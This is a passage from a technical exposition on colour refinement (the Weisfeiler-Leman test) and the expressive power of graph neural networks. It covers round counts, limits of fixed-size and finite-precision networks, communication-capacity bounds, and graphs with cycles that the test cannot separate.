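Colour refinement can also take many rounds to separate two connected trees. Baris (2026), in *Hasse Refinement and Message-Passing Depth for Sheaf-Inspired Learning*, compares the spider with legs of length $2t-1$, $2t+1$ and $M$ to the one with legs of length $2t$, $2t$ and $M$. For $t=M=1$ these are the six-vertex spiders from the earlier examples. By the counting argument, colour refinement first separates the two trees in round $t+1$. Baris adds a vertex in the middle of every edge before running the test, which then takes $2t$ rounds. A richer rule, in which each vertex or edge also uses the colours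 of others of its own kind two steps away, takes $t$ rounds on these modified trees. Baris proves that this rule never reduces the number of rounds by more than a factor of two, and that it separates nothing the original test wouldn't eventually separate.

### Rounds until the colours are stable

In *The Iteration Number of Colour Refinement*, Kiefer and McKay (2020) state that colour refinement on a path with $n$ vertices stabilises after exactly $\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor$ rounds. Round 1 separates the ends from the other vertices, and each later round separates the vertices one step further in.

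Colour refinement reaches a stable partition after two rounds on both $P_5$ and $P_5+P_5$, but it takes three rounds to separate $P_5+P_5$ from $P_4+P_6$. Once the partition of one graph is stable, its groups no longer split, but the next round may still give them different colours from the groups in the other graph. One extra round is always enough. The stopping rule of Pikhurko and Verbitsky compares the two graphs in the first round that leaves the partition of one of them unchanged. If the multisets of colours agree in that round, they agree in every later round.

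Graphs with cycles can take much longer. Kiefer and McKay prove that infinitely many graphs reach the upper bound of $n-1$ rounds, and they call these long-refinement graphs. Apart from the single-vertex graph, the smallest have ten vertices, and there are 16 of that size. For every $n\geq 10$, some graph with $n$ vertices needs at least $n-2$ rounds.

Colour refinement lasts for $n-1$ rounds only if every round splits exactly one group into two, until each vertex has its own colour. Round 1 groups vertices by degree, so such a graph has exactly two different degrees. Kiefer and McKay also show that at most two of its vertices have degree 1. A tree with at most two leaves is a path, and a path stabilises in about half as many rounds, so no tree with two or more vertices is a long-refinement graph.

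*A Classification of Long-Refinement Graphs for Colour Refinement* (Kiefer and de Mel, 2025) describes all long-refinement graphs with degrees up to 4. With one exception, those with degrees up to 3 belong to the families that Kiefer and McKay had found. The paper also proves that, for $n\geq 3$, no two graphs with at most $n$ vertices stay indistinguishable until round $n-1$ and then differ. The slowest known pairs, $n$-vertex graphs constructed by Krebs and Verbitsky, take colour refinement $n-O(\sqrt n)$ rounds to separate.

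Some vertices in the graphs of Krebs and Verbitsky keep equal colours even longer, up to round $2n-16\sqrt n$. Each graph is a long chain of blocks, and the two chains differ only at the far end. A walk from the near end has to go up the whole chain and back to expose the difference. But in trees, vertices whose covers differ always have different colours by round $n$.

### Typical trees and typical graphs

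Most trees are much shallower than a path. A uniformly random tree on $n$ labelled vertices typically has diameter of order $\sqrt n$. Rényi and Szekeres showed in 1967 that the average distance from a random root to the farthest vertex is about $\sqrt{2\pi n}$. For $n=10{,}000$ that is about 250, whereas a path has radius 5,000. The radius is at most the eccentricity of any vertex, so a few hundred layers suffice for a typical tree of this size. This is only an upper bound, and many pairs of trees need fewer layers because their degrees already differ.

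Dense random graphs need very few layers. If each possible edge is present with probability 1/2, colour refinement almost always stabilises after two rounds, as Kiefer and McKay recall. *What can be computed in average anonymous networks?* (2026) proves a related result for networks of identical processors that know $n$. On almost all graphs, four rounds of communication are enough to solve every distributed problem, and three are not. Any two vertices in such a graph are almost surely at most two steps apart, so information does not have far to travel.

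### Trading depth for strength

The 2-dimensional test (2-WL), which colours ordered pairs of vertices, needs far fewer rounds than colour refinement on deep trees. Here $k$-WL means the version that corresponds to counting logic with $k+1$ variables. Pikhurko and Verbitsky prove that every tree with $n$ vertices is defined by a sentence with three variables, counting quantifiers and fewer than $3\log_2 n$ levels of nested quantifiers. 2-WL therefore identifies every tree in fewer than $3\log_2 n$ rounds. With only two variables, the path $P_n$ needs $n/2-O(1)$ levels.

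Refining the colours of pairs is faster than colour refinement, in which information moves by one edge per round. The new colour of a pair $(u,w)$ depends on the colours of $(u,v)$ and $(v,w)$ for every vertex $v$. So if the old colours determine all distances up to $d$, the new ones determine all distances up to $2d$.

For trees in general, the proof repeatedly cuts the tree in half. Every tree has a vertex whose removal leaves branches with at most $n/2$ vertices each. If two trees are not isomorphic, they differ at such a vertex in how many branches of some shape they have. We move to a branch where they differ, pick a vertex that halves it, and continue. Some steps leave a piece with two cut ends, and the proof needs the third variable to track them. Each halving takes at most three levels of quantifiers.

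For $n=1000$, 2-WL needs fewer than 30 rounds, while colour refinement needs 499 to identify the path. But 2-WL has to store a million pairs and compare each with a thousand intermediate vertices, which takes about a billion steps per round. Colour refinement goes through only 999 edges per round. 2-WL is therefore faster only when many processors can work on one round at once. Miller and Reif wrote in a paper on parallel algorithms that no polylogarithmic one (with running time a power of $\log n$) had been known for trees of unbounded degree, but Pikhurko and Verbitsky point out that 2-WL, published in 1968, is such an algorithm.

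The halving argument extends to graphs of small treewidth, which measures how closely a graph resembles a tree. Forests with at least one edge have treewidth 1, and cycles have treewidth 2. Removing some $k+1$ vertices from a graph of treewidth $k$ leaves pieces of at most half its size. Grohe and Verbitsky, in *Testing Graph Isomorphism in Parallel by Playing a Game*, used such cuts to show that the $(4k+3)$-dimensional test identifies graphs of treewidth $k$ in $O(\log n)$ rounds. Levet, Rombach and Sieger (2023), in *Logarithmic Weisfeiler-Leman and Treewidth*, lowered the dimension to $3k+4$. Both formulas give 7 for trees, but Pikhurko and Verbitsky's separate argument for trees needs only 2. *Logarithmic Weisfeiler-Leman Identifies All Planar Graphs* (2021) proves that a test of some fixed dimension also identifies, in $O(\log n)$ rounds, every graph that can be drawn in the plane without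 crossing edges.

Using a higher dimension does not reduce the number of rounds on every graph. Kiefer and de Mel cite a recent lower bound of order $n^{k/2}$ on the number of rounds that $k$-WL can take to stabilise.

### Networks that choose their own depth

A network with a fixed number of layers cannot separate all forests, since for every $L$ there is a path pair that $L$ layers cannot separate. A recurrent network avoids this limit by repeating the same layers as often as the input requires. In *Repetition Makes Perfect*, Rosenbluth and Grohe (2025) study networks with a single recurrent layer that uses sum aggregation, the function $\max(x,0)$ and weights of finite precision. They show that if every vertex also receives the number $n$ and the labels come from a finite set, such a network can compute any computable function of a vertex that depends only on $n$ and the vertex's final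 colour. The same network works for graphs of all sizes, and the construction adds only polynomial time and memory.

For outputs about whole graphs, their theorem covers only connected graphs. Trees are connected, so for any computable invariant, such as the diameter, there is a single recurrent network that computes it on trees of every size. The theorem does not cover forests with several components, because messages cannot pass between components.

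A recurrent network also needs a stopping rule, because a vertex cannot directly detect that the colours have stabilised everywhere. If $n$ is given, the network can stop after $2n$ rounds, since no new distinctions appear after that. In a tree, a vertex can stop without $n$ because its cover is finite. Once its colour after $t$ rounds encodes a tree with no vertex at depth $t$, the component is that tree and further rounds add nothing. This happens when $t$ is one more than the vertex's eccentricity. In a component with a cycle, the cover is infinite, so a network using this rule would never stop.

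Bollen, Van den Bussche and colleagues design a halting mechanism that works on all graphs without the number $n$ in *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus* (2025). Their networks can express every vertex property definable in the graded μ-calculus, a logic that can count neighbours and re-evaluate a condition until nothing changes. One such property is having a path to a red vertex. No fixed number of layers can decide this on all path graphs, because the red vertex may be further away than the layers reach.

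## How large and how precise must the network be?

In the earlier proofs, the networks that match colour refinement grow with the graphs. The ability of a fixed-size network to distinguish trees depends on its activation, the nonlinear function it applies in each layer. With the ReLU activation, $\max(x,0)$, every fixed network fails to distinguish the roots of some trees that colour refinement separates in two rounds. A single sigmoid neuron separates all of these roots, but only if it computes with unlimited precision. Whatever the activation, a vector needs about $1.56n$ bits to separate all trees with $n$ vertices.

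### Trees that a fixed ReLU network confuses

Let $T[k_1,\dots,k_m]$ be the tree whose root has $m$ neighbours of degrees $k_1,\dots,k_m$ and whose other vertices are all leaves. Round 2 of colour refinement separates the roots of any two such trees with different lists of degrees.

Suppose that a ReLU network starts with the same vector at every vertex. After one layer, each coordinate of a vertex's vector is a function $g$ of its degree, and the graph of $g$ consists of finitely many straight pieces. If $k$ is so large that $k-1$, $k$ and $k+1$ all lie on the last piece, then

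$$g(k-1)+g(k+1)=2g(k).$$

The roots of $T[k-1,k+1]$ and $T[k,k]$ therefore receive the same sum from their neighbours in the second layer. They also had the same vector before this layer, because both have degree 2, so the second layer gives them the same new vector.

Further layers may separate this pair. In the third layer, a neighbour of the root with degree $k$ adds up the vectors of its $k-1$ leaves. Those vectors already depend on $k$, so the sum can contain terms in $k^2$, and $(k-1)^2 + (k+1)^2$ is 2 more than $2k^2$. However, some other lists of degrees have the same sum and the same sum of squares, such as $k, k+4, k+5$ and $k+1, k+2, k+6$ for every $k$.

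Khalife and Basu (2023), in *On the Power of Graph Neural Networks*, consider fixed networks whose activation consists of finitely many polynomial pieces. They prove that for any such network and any number $I$, there are two non-isomorphic trees $T[k_1,\dots,k_m]$ and $T[k'_1,\dots,k'_m]$ whose roots have equal vectors in all of the first $I$ iterations. Aamand and co-workers had already shown in 2022 that fixed ReLU networks are weaker than networks that may grow.

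The proof compares the number of trees with the number of values that the root can take. After a given number of iterations, each coordinate at the root is a piecewise polynomial function of $k_1,\dots,k_m$. Its degree is at most $q$, where $q$ depends on the network and $I$ but not on $m$, because extra branches add terms to the sums without raising the degree.

Suppose first that the function is a single polynomial. The order of the branches does not matter, so the polynomial is symmetric. Every symmetric polynomial of degree at most $q$ depends only on the first $q$ elementary symmetric polynomials

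$$s_1=\sum_i k_i,\qquad s_2=\sum_{i<j}k_ik_j,\qquad \dots,\qquad s_q.$$

If no $k_i$ exceeds $M$, then $s_j$ is at most a constant times $M^j$, so the list $(s_1,\dots,s_q)$ takes at most a constant times $M^{1+2+\dots+q}$ values. There are $\binom{M+m-1}{m}$ ways to choose the degrees, and this number grows like $M^m$. If $m$ is greater than $1+2+\dots+q$ and $M$ is large enough, two different choices must give the same list. The two roots then have the same value.

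With several pieces, we apply the count to the piece that contains the most trees. The number of pieces does not depend on $M$, so a large $M$ still gives more trees than values. However, a symmetric function can have pieces that are not symmetric. For example, the pieces of $\max(k_1,k_2)$ are $k_1$ and $k_2$. For such pieces we can use another fact from the proof of Khalife and Basu, that the coefficients are whole-number combinations of a fixed set of real numbers whose size does not depend on $m$ either. A few whole numbers, each at most a constant times a power of $M$, therefore determine the value, and for large $m$ there are again more trees than values.

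The same counting argument applies to outputs for whole trees. If every $k_i$ is at least 2, the root is the only centre, so different lists give non-isomorphic trees. A fixed readout that sums the vectors and applies a ReLU network is also piecewise polynomial with bounded degree, so it gives at least two of these trees the same output.

Depth two is the smallest depth at which this happens. The roots of stars differ only in degree, so one neuron with an injective activation separates all stars by their roots in one iteration. In the theorem, we fix the number of iterations first and then find the trees, so it does not exclude a recurrent network that runs longer on larger trees. It therefore does not contradict Rosenbluth and Grohe's result on recurrent ReLU networks.

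### One neuron with a different activation

Now let every vertex start with the number 1, and let each layer add a vertex's own number to those of its neighbours and apply an activation $\sigma$. After one layer, a vertex of degree $d$ has the value $\sigma(1+d)$. After two layers, the root of $T[k_1,\dots,k_m]$ has the value

$$\sigma\Big(\sigma(1+m)+\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma(1+k_i)\Big).$$

Khalife and Basu prove that this value determines the list $k_1,\dots,k_m$ if $\sigma$ is the exponential function, the sigmoid $e^x/(1+e^x)$, or the hyperbolic sine, cosine or tangent. So a network with one neuron and two iterations separates the roots of all non-isomorphic trees of depth two.

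For the exponential function, equal values at two roots mean that two sums of powers of $e$ are equal. The exponents are whole numbers and $e$ is not algebraic (not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients), so each exponent must occur equally often in both sums. The sums therefore have the same number of terms, so both roots have the same number of neighbours. After we cancel the term for the root itself, the degrees of the neighbours agree too. The fact that $e$ is not algebraic is a special case of the Lindemann-Weierstrass theorem, which states that $e^{a_1},\dots,e^{a_r}$ are linearly independent over the algebraic numbers if $a_1,\dots,a_r$ are distinct algebraic numbers.

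For the sigmoid, we multiply out the denominators and get a polynomial equation in $e$. Since $e$ is not algebraic, the equation must hold with any variable $z$ in place of $e$:

$$\sum_i\frac{z^{a_i}}{1+z^{a_i}}=\sum_i\frac{z^{b_i}}{1+z^{b_i}}.$$

For small $z$, the term with the smallest exponent dominates each side, so the smallest exponents agree. We cancel these two terms and repeat the argument until no terms are left.

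The smallest pair from the ReLU example is $T[1,3]$ and $T[2,2]$. The sigmoid neuron gives their roots about 0.9435 and 0.9457.

In 2023, Tal Amir and colleagues proved more generally that one number per vertex is enough to match colour refinement on all graphs, for any activation that is analytic (near each point, its Taylor series gives its value) and not a polynomial. *On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs* (Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas, 2024) gives a shorter proof in which the network has a single parameter $\gamma$.

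The construction of Morris and colleagues needs as many coordinates as there are colours, because it keeps the colours' vectors linearly independent over the reals. But a multiset contains each colour a whole number of times, so the vectors only need to be linearly independent over the rationals. Single numbers can meet this condition, as the square roots $\sqrt2,\sqrt3,\sqrt5,\dots$ of the primes do. Bravo and colleagues use these square roots as codes for the starting labels.

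Suppose that the numbers $f(v)$ for different colours are independent in this sense in some round. On a graph with $n$ vertices, the next layer first computes

$$x_v=n\,f(v)+\sum_{w\in N(v)}f(w).$$

By independence, $x_v$ determines how often each number occurs in it. Since $v$ has fewer than $n$ neighbours, only its own number occurs $n$ or more times. The remaining occurrences give the multiset of its neighbours' numbers, so $x_v$ determines the new colour of $v$.

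The numbers $x_v$ may not be independent, but the new values $\sigma(\gamma x_v)$ are independent for all but countably many $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Any combination of these new values with fixed rational coefficients, not all zero, is an analytic function of $\gamma$ that is not zero everywhere, so it has only finitely many zeros between 0 and 1. There are only countably many such combinations, so only countably many values of $\gamma$ are excluded. On unlabelled graphs the factor $n$ is unnecessary, and the same one-number network works for graphs of every size.

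### What rounding leaves of this

These proofs require exact real numbers, but computers usually store a number in 32 or 64 bits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sigmoid $\sigma(x)$ rounds to exactly 1 for every whole number $x\geq18$, so all vertices with 17 or more neighbours have the same value after one layer of the one-neuron network. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same happens to vertices with 37 or more neighbours.

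Further layers may not help. In 32-bit arithmetic, the roots of $T[29,31]$ and $T[30,30]$ have the same value in every layer, because their neighbours have so many leaves that the sigmoid always rounds to 1. The exponential function overflows at much smaller degrees. A neighbour of degree 4 contributes $e^5\approx148$ to the sum at the root, and $e^{148}$ is far above the largest 32-bit number, about $3.4\times10^{38}$.

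A small $\gamma$ keeps the sigmoid away from 1 for longer. Bravo and colleagues drew 50 random values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and ran the one-number network on two collections of 300 sparse random graphs, each with 50 to 250 vertices. In each collection, at least 44 of the 50 values produced exactly the same groups as colour refinement on all 300 graphs. They also found that the number of bits of precision the network needs grows roughly like $\log n$ on random graphs with up to 3,000 vertices.

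This test is easier than separating all trees, because the network only has to group the vertices correctly within one graph. A graph with $n$ vertices has at most $n$ colours, so $\log_2 n$ bits are enough to name them. The number of different trees is much larger.

### The cost of simulating colour refinement on one graph

In *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test* (2022), Aamand, Chen and colleagues construct small ReLU networks that reproduce colour refinement on any given graph with high probability. They compare the resources these networks need with those needed by the two original constructions.

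| Construction | Size of a vertex's vector | Parameters per round | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | $O(n)$ | at least of order $2^n$ | the same for all graphs |
| Morris and colleagues | $O(n)$ | a power of $n$ | chosen for each graph |
| Aamand and colleagues | $O(\log n)$ bits | a power of $\log n$ | random, with a small chance of error |

Their network gives each colour a random short code. Let $F$ be a prime number that is at least $2n$ and at most some power of $n$. Each colour has a number $z$ from 0 to $F-1$, and one round works as follows:

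1. The network looks up entry $z$ in each of $C\log n$ random lists of zeros and ones, where $C$ is a constant. The results form the vector of the vertex.
2. Each vertex adds up its own vector and those of its neighbours. If two vertices have different multisets of colours, a given coordinate of their sums agrees with probability at most 2/3. All coordinates agree with probability at most $(2/3)^{C\log n}$, which is tiny if $C$ is large.
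3. The network multiplies the coordinates of the sum by random numbers, adds the results and takes the remainder after division by $F$. This gives the new $z$. Two different sums get the same remainder with probability at most $1/F$.

The network computes entries of the random lists as needed, since storing them would take $F$ parameters per list. It uses a pseudorandom generator that starts from only $O(\log n)$ random bits. A ReLU network can do this with a number of units polynomial in $\log n$. Each round of colour refinement then takes $O(\log n)$ ordinary layers inside the update function. The update function can be made shallower by using more units.

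Aamand and colleagues tested the method by simulating its calculations, with truly random lists in place of the generator. On sparse random graphs, at least 70% of the runs reproduced colour refinement exactly with codes of about $3\log n$ bits. On Cora, a network of citations between 2,708 scientific papers, all 30 runs succeeded with 35 bits. Colour refinement stabilised within five rounds on every graph, so these tests do not show how the method performs on deep trees. The theory does cover deep trees: errors can accumulate over many rounds, but slightly longer codes compensate.

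Codes much shorter than $\log n$ bits cannot work. The proof uses a forest of stars of about $\sqrt n$ different sizes, with two copies of each. We pick one leaf in each star. After two rounds, the leaf's colour determines the size of its star, but the leaf receives information only from the centre, along one edge. Since there are about $\sqrt n$ possible sizes, some message along such an edge must contain at least of order $\log\sqrt n=\tfrac12\log n$ bits.

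A second lower bound concerns the number of ReLU units. A network with $H$ of them divides its input space into at most $2^H$ regions and is linear on each. If there are too few regions, then for some $a$ the inputs $3a$, $3a+1$ and $3a+2$ lie in the same region, and the network cannot distinguish two neighbours with the inputs $3a$ and $3a+2$ from two that both have the input $3a+1$. This is the same collision as in $T[k-1,k+1]$ and $T[k,k]$. To avoid it when the inputs can take $F$ values, the network needs at least on the order of $\log F$ units. The bound assumes that an adversary may choose the inputs for a single round. Aamand and colleagues leave open whether it also holds for inputs from earlier rounds.

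### The number of bits for all trees

To separate two particular trees, we can run this random network on both. To separate all trees with $n$ vertices by one fixed set of weights, the output must take a different value for each tree. In 1948 Richard Otter found that the number of trees with $n$ vertices, up to isomorphism, is approximately

$$0.535\cdot\frac{\alpha^n}{n^{5/2}},\qquad \alpha\approx2.9557652.$$

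A vector with $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ values. Since $\log_2\alpha\approx1.5635$, separating all these trees requires $b$ to be at least about $1.56n-2.5\log_2 n$.

Finite precision limits the one-number networks in practice. There are 5,469,566,585 trees with 29 vertices but only 4,294,967,296 32-bit patterns, so a single 32-bit output must be the same for at least two of these trees, whatever the activation and however long the network runs. The same happens to a single 64-bit output by 51 vertices.

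A more typical vector has 64 numbers of 32 bits each, or 2,048 bits in total, so it can take at most $2^{2048}$ values. The number of trees with $n$ vertices exceeds this once $n$ reaches about 1,330, and from then on at least two trees of the same size must share a vector. This limit is generous because it assumes that the network uses every bit pattern before repeating one.

The count does not determine which trees collide. In principle, 20 bits are enough to distinguish a million different trees, however large they are. The network of Aamand and colleagues can use so few bits for the same reason. If its readout adds up the vertex vectors of the last layer, the output has only $(\log n)^2$ bits, up to a constant factor. For large $n$, every choice of weights therefore gives many pairs of different trees the same output. But the pairs depend on the weights, and for any given pair, almost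 every choice of weights gives the two trees different outputs.

### How much information can cross an edge

The messages between vertices may also be too small, even if the output is large enough. Loukas (2020), in *How hard is to distinguish graphs with graph neural networks?*, measures this with what he calls communication capacity. We divide the vertices of a graph into two sets and count the symbols that the network can send between them, in both directions, during one full run. Let layer $\ell$ send messages of $m_\ell$ symbols, and let each vertex store $w_\ell$ symbols. The capacity is then at most

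$$\text{cut}\cdot\sum_{\ell}\min(m_\ell,w_\ell)+\sum_\ell\gamma_\ell,$$

where the cut is the number of edges between the two sets, counted once for each direction. The number $\gamma_\ell$ is the size of a global memory that all vertices can use, and it is zero in an ordinary message-passing network.

Loukas compares this with the amount of information that the task requires. Imagine that Alice knows one half of a tree, Bob knows the other half, and a single edge joins the halves. Each half is a tree with $n/2$ vertices. Alice and Bob exchange messages until both know the isomorphism class of the whole tree. A tree has at most one edge that splits it into equal halves, so different pairs of halves always give non-isomorphic trees. If there are $c$ trees with $n/2$ vertices, there are at least $c(c+1)/2$ possible answers, and each answer needs its own record of messages. The longest record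 must therefore have at least about

$$\log_2\frac{c^2}{2}\approx1.56n-5\log_2 n$$

bits. This is linear in $n$, and a linear number is also enough, since Alice and Bob can simply describe their halves to each other.

For connected graphs in general, the same argument gives a quadratic bound. There are $2^{v(v-1)/2}$ graphs on $v$ numbered vertices, and almost all are connected. Each isomorphism class contains at most $v!$ of them, so the logarithm of the number of classes is still about $v^2/2$. Two halves with $v=n/2$ vertices each therefore require about $n^2/4$ bits.

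A message-passing network can replace Alice and Bob, so it must be able to send at least as many bits between the two halves of the graph as they need to exchange. If only one edge joins the halves, the product of depth, width and bits per number must grow at least linearly with $n$. This bound also holds on average over random halves, whereas an argument based only on distances would give a bound of order $\sqrt n$. Unlike the limits from colour refinement, these bounds still apply if every vertex has a unique identifier.

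For ordinary number formats, the capacity bound is weaker than the output bound. Ten layers that each send 64 32-bit numbers can carry 40,960 bits across an edge, counting both directions. The capacity bound therefore excludes only trees with more than about 26,000 vertices, whereas a final vector of the same width already fails at about 1,330 vertices.

The theorem also assumes that, at some vertices, the answer can be computed from the vertex's final vector alone. A sum readout can combine partial information from different parts of the tree, so vertices in one half may not need any information about the other. The bound therefore does not strictly apply to a network with a sum readout.

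### An experiment with 420 networks

Loukas trained networks to classify graphs by isomorphism class in 12 tasks. Four tasks used connected graphs with 6, 8, 10 or 12 vertices, and eight used trees with an even number of vertices from 8 to 22. He built each graph by joining two halves of equal size with an edge. The number of tree classes rose from 3 at 8 vertices to 5,671 at 20. For each task he trained 35 networks with GIN layers and a sum readout, one for each combination of a depth from 2 to 8 and a width of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16.

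Accuracy depended strongly on capacity, and larger graphs needed more of it. To classify 99% of the connected graphs correctly, a network needed a capacity of 4 for graphs with 6 vertices, 8 for 8 vertices, 24 for 10 vertices and 112 for 12 vertices. Depth and width were largely interchangeable, except that very shallow networks failed because information could not travel across the whole graph. Networks below the theoretical bound also did badly on their training data, so their errors were not due to poor generalisation.

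A larger network, with 10 layers of width 32, reached 100% accuracy on unseen examples of trees with up to 18 vertices. Its accuracy fell to 97.35% at 20 vertices and 82.92% at 22, although it still classified all its training examples correctly. Loukas attributes this drop to overfitting, which more training data can reduce.

These results should be applied to colour refinement with caution, because the experiment tests capacity, not the theorem on trees. The vertices carried identifiers in random order, so the networks could use information that colour refinement does not have, and they had to learn that the order was irrelevant. Loukas also drew the theoretical bounds as if each neuron carried one bit. The networks computed with real numbers, which can carry more, so the close match between accuracy and the bound partly depends on this assumption.

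### One network for graphs of every size

Precision also affects which properties a single fixed network can compute on graphs of every size. Hauke and Wałęga (2026), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C^2*, study networks in which every layer may also use a readout over all vertices. They prove that one such network can compute a first-order property that no single C² formula defines. This does not conflict with the earlier theorem on C², which concerns pairs of graphs and allows a different sentence for each pair.

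For example, a network with three layers can recognise strict linear orders, the directed graphs whose vertices can be ranked so that each vertex has edges to exactly the vertices ranked above it. The first layer gives a vertex with $d$ incoming edges the number $10^d$. The second layer adds up, for each vertex, the numbers of the vertices that have an edge to it. In a linear order with four vertices, the last vertex receives $1+10+100=111$. The third layer checks that no two vertices have the same number of incoming edges, and that the sum at a vertex with $d$ incoming edges consists of exactly $d$ ones. The network has a fixed number of layers and at most two numbers per vertex, but an order with 1,000 vertices requires numbers with about 1,000 digits.

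At the other extreme, some networks count equal neighbours only up to a fixed limit $c$ and treat any larger number as $c$. Luo and Virtema study a general form of these networks. In the ordinary case, where messages pass along edges, the networks can compute exactly the vertex properties that graded modal logic can express. Its formulas can state that at least $k$ neighbours of a vertex meet some condition, but cannot refer to vertices elsewhere in the graph.

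Rounding can impose such a limit by accident. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first layer of the one-neuron sigmoid network counts neighbours only up to 17. If every layer has a limit of this kind and the labels come from a finite set, only finitely many vectors are possible at a vertex after $L$ layers, even though there are infinitely many trees of depth two.

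## What goes wrong when a graph has cycles?

Colour refinement can fail to distinguish graphs with cycles because different graphs of the same size can have the same infinite universal cover. The final colours of a connected graph depend only on its universal cover and its number of vertices, which determine the graph if it is a tree, but not always if it has a cycle. The test still detects whether a graph contains a cycle, and it distinguishes any two non-isomorphic connected graphs with exactly one cycle each. It can fail to distinguish even connected graphs when they have two or more cycles, such as the carbon skeletons of two real molecules.

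### How two graphs come to share a cover

A graph $H$ covers a graph $G$ if we can map $H$ onto $G$ so that the neighbours of each vertex go one-to-one to the neighbours of its image. For example, the six-vertex cycle covers the triangle. If we number the cycle's vertices 0 to 5 in order and the triangle's 0 to 2, we can send each number to its remainder after division by 3. Every vertex has the same colour as its image in round 0 and, because the neighbours correspond one-to-one, in every later round. Krebs and Verbitsky prove that $H$ and $G$ also have the same universal cover, and that the only connected graph that covers a tree is the tree itself.

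Any connected graph $G$ with a cycle has a connected cover twice its size. To construct it, take two copies of $G$, choose an edge $uv$ on a cycle, and let $u'v'$ be the same edge in the second copy. Then replace these two edges with $uv'$ and $u'v$. Each of the four vertices swaps one neighbour for another of the same colour, so every vertex gets the same colour in each round as it did before the swap. Colour refinement therefore cannot distinguish the new graph from two separate copies of $G$. But the new graph is connected, because removing an edge from a cycle leaves each copy connected and the new edges join the copies. If $G$ is a triangle, the new graph is the six-vertex cycle.

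This exchange has no effect on trees. Removing $uv$ from a tree splits it into a branch containing $u$ and a branch containing $v$. The two new edges join each $u$-branch to a $v$-branch, which gives two copies of the original tree.

*A Topological characterisation of Weisfeiler-Leman equivalence classes* (Bamberger, 2022) states the general rule, which goes back to a 1982 theorem of Leighton. Colour refinement fails to distinguish two connected graphs exactly when they have the same number of vertices and the same universal cover. We already know that equal colours imply equal covers. For the converse, two connected graphs with the same cover have the same final colours, though perhaps not equally often. Suppose each vertex of a cell $X$ has $p$ neighbours in a cell $Y$, and each vertex of $Y$ has $q$ neighbours in $X$. Then $p|X|=q|Y|$, since both sides count the edges between the cells,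 and this fixes the ratio of their sizes. In a connected graph, edges lead from any cell to any other, so all the ratios are fixed, and the total number of vertices then determines the size of every cell.

For disconnected graphs, Bamberger groups the components by their covers. Two graphs have the same colours exactly when, for every cover, the components with that cover have the same total number of vertices in both graphs. As in the proof for forests, this total determines the number of components if the cover is finite, but not if it is infinite. For example, there are nine ways to build a graph with 12 vertices out of separate cycles, from one 12-vertex cycle to four triangles, and colour refinement cannot distinguish any two of them.

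### Regular graphs

A graph is $d$-regular if every vertex has $d$ neighbours. On an unlabelled regular graph, all vertices share one colour in every round, so the test can distinguish two $d$-regular graphs only by their number of vertices. For $d\geq2$, all $d$-regular graphs have the same universal cover, the infinite tree in which every vertex has $d$ neighbours.

The smallest connected examples with $d=3$ have six vertices. One is the triangular prism, which is two triangles with an edge between each pair of matching corners. The other is $K_{3,3}$, which contains no triangles because its vertices form two groups of three and its edges join every vertex to the three in the other group.

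The number of such graphs grows quickly, and there are 510,489 connected 3-regular graphs with 20 vertices. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* points out that two of them are the carbon skeletons of decaprismane and dodecahedrane, which both have the formula C₂₀H₂₀. The carbon atoms of decaprismane form a prism with ten-sided ends, and those of dodecahedrane form a dodecahedron. The first skeleton has rings of four atoms, while the shortest rings in the second have five. Including the hydrogen atoms does not help distinguish the molecules, because every carbon atom in both gains one leaf.

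### Connected graphs with one cycle

If both graphs are connected and have exactly one cycle each, the test still succeeds.

Let $G$ be a connected graph whose only cycle has length $\ell$. Each vertex of the cycle is the root of a tree, which may be just that vertex. Let $T_0,T_1,\dots,T_{\ell-1}$ be these trees in order around the cycle. The universal cover of $G$ is a line, infinite in both directions, with the trees $T_0,\dots,T_{\ell-1}$ attached in repeating order. The attached trees are finite, so this line is the only path in the cover that is infinite in both directions.

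Now let $H$ be a connected graph with the same colours as $G$. The two graphs have equally many vertices and the same degrees, so they have equally many edges. A connected graph has exactly one cycle if and only if it has as many edges as vertices, so $H$ also has exactly one cycle, of length $\ell'$. Both graphs have the same cover, so both cycles unroll to the same line with the same trees attached. We can read each cycle from any vertex in either direction, so we can let both start at the same point of the line and run the same way. The vertices of $G$ then correspond to the first $\ell$ positions on the line and their trees, and those of $H$ to the first $\ell'$ positions and their trees. Every position contributes at least one vertex, so a graph with a longer cycle would have more vertices, and therefore $\ell=\ell'$. Both graphs have the same trees in the same order around cycles of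 the same length, so they are isomorphic.

A connected graph with one cycle can therefore share its colours only with a disconnected graph. *Canonical labeling of sparse random graphs* (Verbitsky and Zhukovskii, 2024) shows that every component of the disconnected graph has exactly one cycle and that the lengths of these cycles add up to $\ell$, the length of the original cycle. For example, an eight-vertex cycle with a leaf on every second vertex has the same colours as two separate squares, each with leaves at two opposite corners. The pattern of leaves repeats every two vertices, so it fits around a square as well as the longer cycle. A six-vertex cycle with a single leaf has no such counterpart, because its pattern does not repeat within the cycle.

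### Connected graphs with two cycles

A connected graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges has $m-n+1$ independent cycles, which is the number of edges we must remove to turn it into a tree. Colour refinement can fail to distinguish non-isomorphic connected graphs with two independent cycles.

Take two triangles, $abc$ and $def$, and join them by the edge $cd$. Then replace the edges $ab$ and $ef$ with $ae$ and $bf$. The result is a grid with two rows, $a,c,b$ and $e,d,f$. Both graphs have six vertices and seven edges, and colour refinement gives each vertex the same colour in both.

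| Vertex | Neighbours in the joined triangles | Neighbours in the grid | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | e, c | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| b | a, c | f, c | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| c | a, b, d | a, b, d | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| d | c, e, f | c, e, f | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| e | d, f | d, a | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| f | d, e | d, b | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Colour 1 marks vertices with two neighbours, and colour 2 marks those with three. Colour 3 stands for the pair $(1,\{\!\{1,2\}\!\})$ and colour 4 for $(2,\{\!\{1,1,2\}\!\})$. Round 2 groups the vertices in the same way as round 1, so the colouring is stable and further rounds will never distinguish the graphs.

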